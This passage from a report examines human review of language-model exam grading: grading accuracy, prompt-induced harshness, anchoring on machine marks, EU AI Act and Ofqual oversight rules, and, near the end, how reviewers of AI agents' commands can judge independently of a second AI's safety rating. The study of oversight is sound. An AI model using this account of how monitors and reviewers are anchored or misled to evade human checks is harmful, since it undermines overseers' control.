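Like Texas, the platform needs blind review of a random sample to find mistakes the model made with high confidence, and it should hide the model's label from the first reviewer.

### Instructors who review a language model's grades

Grading exams with a language model is the closest case to essay scoring, and the best models can now grade very well. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) tested models on the computer-vision exams of 570 students, each of which two people had also graded. The best of 171 combinations of model and settings was off by an average of 1.64 marks out of 35, while the two human graders differed by 2.61.

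The same models could fail badly after a small change in their instructions. A short introduction telling the model to be a strict grader raised the average error to 8 marks or more out of 35 for 14 of 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three of the 14 stopped grading altogether. Two sentences about withholding credit caused these failures, one of which told the model never to give partial credit. An instructor would probably notice an error that large. A smaller shift is more dangerous because it can look like an ordinary difference in standards.

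Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, found such shifts in six newer model configurations. The models' total marks on a mathematics exam differed from the human marks by about 15 on average with a strict prompt and by about 11 with a more generous one. The researchers wrote the generous prompt after seeing that the strict one was too harsh on this exam, and they had only 28 students' papers, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

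A closer match in marks didn't always mean a better ranking of students. For one version of Gemini, the generous prompt cut the average error from 12.66 to 8.00 marks but lowered the correlation with human totals from 0.58 to 0.34. With so few papers, the fall in correlation could be partly chance. If it is real, it matters to a reviewer, because an instructor who finds that every mark is ten too low can add ten, but can fix a wrong ranking only by rereading the work.

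Even the direction of a model's bias is hard to predict. A study reported in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) found that AI tools typically gave higher marks than people. But *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* cites work by Wang and colleagues in which language models were harsher than human raters. Reviewers therefore have to know how their own model behaves on their own exam, rather than rely on a general rule that AI is generous.

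#### A small bias near a grade boundary

On the 20-mark exam in the Claude Code study, the average bias of 0.68 marks could change many grades. Suppose the human marks are right, grades change every two marks, and students' marks are spread evenly. Then every student less than 0.68 marks below a boundary moves up a grade, which is 34 per cent of the class (0.68 ÷ 2). If an instructor reviews every paper but gives the machine's mark a weight of 0.4, about 14 per cent of students still get too high a grade.

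A common remedy is to let the machine handle clear cases and send those near a grade boundary to a person. This saves work only when grade bands are wide compared with the machine's errors. When boundaries are two marks apart, every student is within one mark of a boundary, so a one-mark safety margin would send the whole class to the instructor.

Pass–fail decisions raise the same issue. The Claude Code study describes earlier research by Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk on 252 thermodynamics exams. When an older version of GPT-4 passed a student, it was right about 95 per cent of the time, but it passed only about half of the students who should have passed. If 70 students in a class of 100 deserved to pass, it would pass about 37 and fail 63, and 35 of those 63 would deserve to pass. A person would have to review every fail to find them, and an instructor who sees the machine's fail first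 may be slow to overturn it. The Greek teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague on this kind of harsh error.

#### What "the person decides" means

Schools and universities often promise that a person makes the final decision, but this can describe very different jobs. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) quotes a high-school engineering teacher who used AI for fast first-pass feedback but said, "I still review and make final grading decisions". That teacher has full authority over the grade but starts from the AI's feedback.

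Sapkota and Murshed propose a narrower role for the instructor. A second AI step compares grades across the class and flags those that look inconsistent, doubtful or badly supported. The instructor then approves, revises or rejects the flagged grades. This should catch a student whom the machine treated differently from classmates. It's much less likely to catch a prompt that makes the machine too strict with everyone, because those grades would be consistent with one another. The researchers tested the models' grading but not how well instructors would review it.

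Flagging by confidence also needs care. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* found that the confidence ratings models gave their own marks were uninformative. Texas avoids this problem by estimating confidence separately. Even a good filter can leave a lot of work, though. In a GPT-5 study of calculus exams that the Claude Code paper cites, a strict filter brought the machine's marks much closer to teaching assistants' marks but left about 70 per cent of the items for people to grade.

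*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a more direct way to protect the grade. Eleven teaching assistants on a university course graded each piece of work before a browser tool showed them an AI draft of the written feedback, so the draft could influence their comments but couldn't anchor the grade.

### What the law asks of a human overseer

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due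 to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as grading.

These rules require more than a person's presence, but they don't require independent judgment. A trained teacher who knows about automation bias and can change any mark could still see every machine mark first and move their own mark halfway towards it. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Both people can still see the machine's match, and the Act has no equivalent rule for exam marks.

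The Act may also regulate a check-score system less strictly than one that marks first. It can exempt software that only checks a person's finished decisions for departures from their usual pattern, and its recitals mention a teacher's grading as an example. It is less clear whether an engine that scores every essay would qualify.

#### England's exam regulator

England's rules focus more directly on human judgment. Ofqual (2024) states that AI can't be the sole marker of students' work, partly because marking decisions require human judgment. It also cites the risks of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. The regulator updated its policy paper in July 2026 but said that its regulatory approach "remains the same" (notice reproduced in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* by BATOD, a British association for teachers of deaf children).

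How much a person must do is less certain. Ofqual's definition of an assessor, quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, covers a person who marks work or reviews marking, using set criteria to make judgments, so someone who reviews a machine's marks might count as an assessor. But Williamson states in a working paper for Ofqual, *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), that using AI as a "sole or primary marker" would break the current rules. That would seem to rule out having a machine mark everything first and a person only approve the results.

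Williamson considers several roles for people if the rules ever changed, from marking every response a second time to monitoring only the statistics, but leaves open what kind and degree of human involvement would be enough. According to Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), Williamson also warns that people who review AI marks may anchor on them or review them uncritically, and notes that marking in parallel avoids anchoring.

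According to the same paper, properly reviewing every response by hand brings no efficiency gain. Wonkhe concludes that first-pass AI marking saves time only if the academic doesn't really redo the thinking. This is largely right where one person used to mark each piece of work. But the GRE saved money by replacing many second human readings with an engine, while the first rater still scored every essay blind. An exam with only one human marker has no second reading to replace, so only better marking could justify adding a machine check.

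#### Academic judgment at universities

British universities have another reason to care about independent judgment. In England and Wales, the body that hears student complaints can't overrule a university on academic judgment, meaning matters where an academic expert's opinion is essential, but it can examine the facts and whether the process was fair. Wonkhe argues that "who, or what, decided this mark?" is a question of fact, so a university that lets academics sign off machine marks may lose some of its protection from appeals.

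No ruling has yet fully tested that argument. In a 2025 case, a student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The complaints body gave more weight to the marker's account of marking it than to an AI-detection tool. Such an account would be harder to rely on if the marker had started from a machine's grade. A university would have much better evidence that an expert had formed a view if it stored the academic's own mark before showing them the machine's.

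### Which findings carry over

The table assesses whether the main findings from essay scoring apply to people who review other AI outputs. "Transfers" means there is good evidence from other work or the finding follows from arithmetic that doesn't depend on essays.

| Finding from essay scoring | Verdict for other AI outputs | Evidence or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals drift even when the group average is steady | Transfers with conditions | Likely for repeated judgments on a fixed scale; little evidence on reviewers of long AI outputs |
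| A visible answer pulls people towards it | Transfers | Labelling, radiology and pathology all show it, but its strength varies |
| Agreement can rise while independence falls | Transfers | Models' F1 scores rose when people had seen their suggestions |
| Extra reviewers add less if they all see the same output | Transfers | Majorities of five labellers moved strongly towards the suggestions |
| Comparing two answers misses errors they share | Transfers | Adding models to the video system would have brought little benefit |
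| Routing can focus people on doubtful cases | Transfers with conditions | Confidence must predict accuracy, and a random sample must cover the rest |
| Hiding the machine's answer protects judgment | Transfers with conditions | The reviewer needs material to judge and the skill to judge it |
| Planted errors can reveal deference | Transfers with conditions | The planted errors must resemble the machine's real ones |
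| Asking people to judge reasoning reduces shared errors | Untested | Essay programmes haven't established this either |
| Months of checking machine scores erode judgment | Untested | Essay studies haven't followed such raters, and medical results are mixed |

The condition about skill matters more as machines improve. Suppose a reviewer's error variance is 2 and the machine's is 0.25, with independent errors. The best weighting gives the machine's answer 89 per cent of the weight and reduces the error variance only from 0.25 to 0.22. An independent human opinion on the whole answer therefore adds little, unless the person can catch occasional large mistakes. The reviewer may be more useful on a smaller question that they can answer well, such as whether a cited document supports a particular claim.

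Reviewers need to see the AI-generated report or command they are checking, but an organisation can still hide other machines' assessments of it. For example, if a second AI system has rated a command as safe, the reviewer can judge the risk from the command and its context before seeing that rating, and software can then compare the two judgments. This prevents the second system's rating from leading the reviewer into error, though a command that looks harmless may still mislead both.

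The comparison also has to happen before the command runs. An essay programme can send a disputed score to a third reader the next day, but an agent that waits a day for each approval is much less useful. Organisations could reserve the slower check for irreversible actions. Reviewers would then have fewer requests to check, but dangerous ones might still be rare enough to miss.
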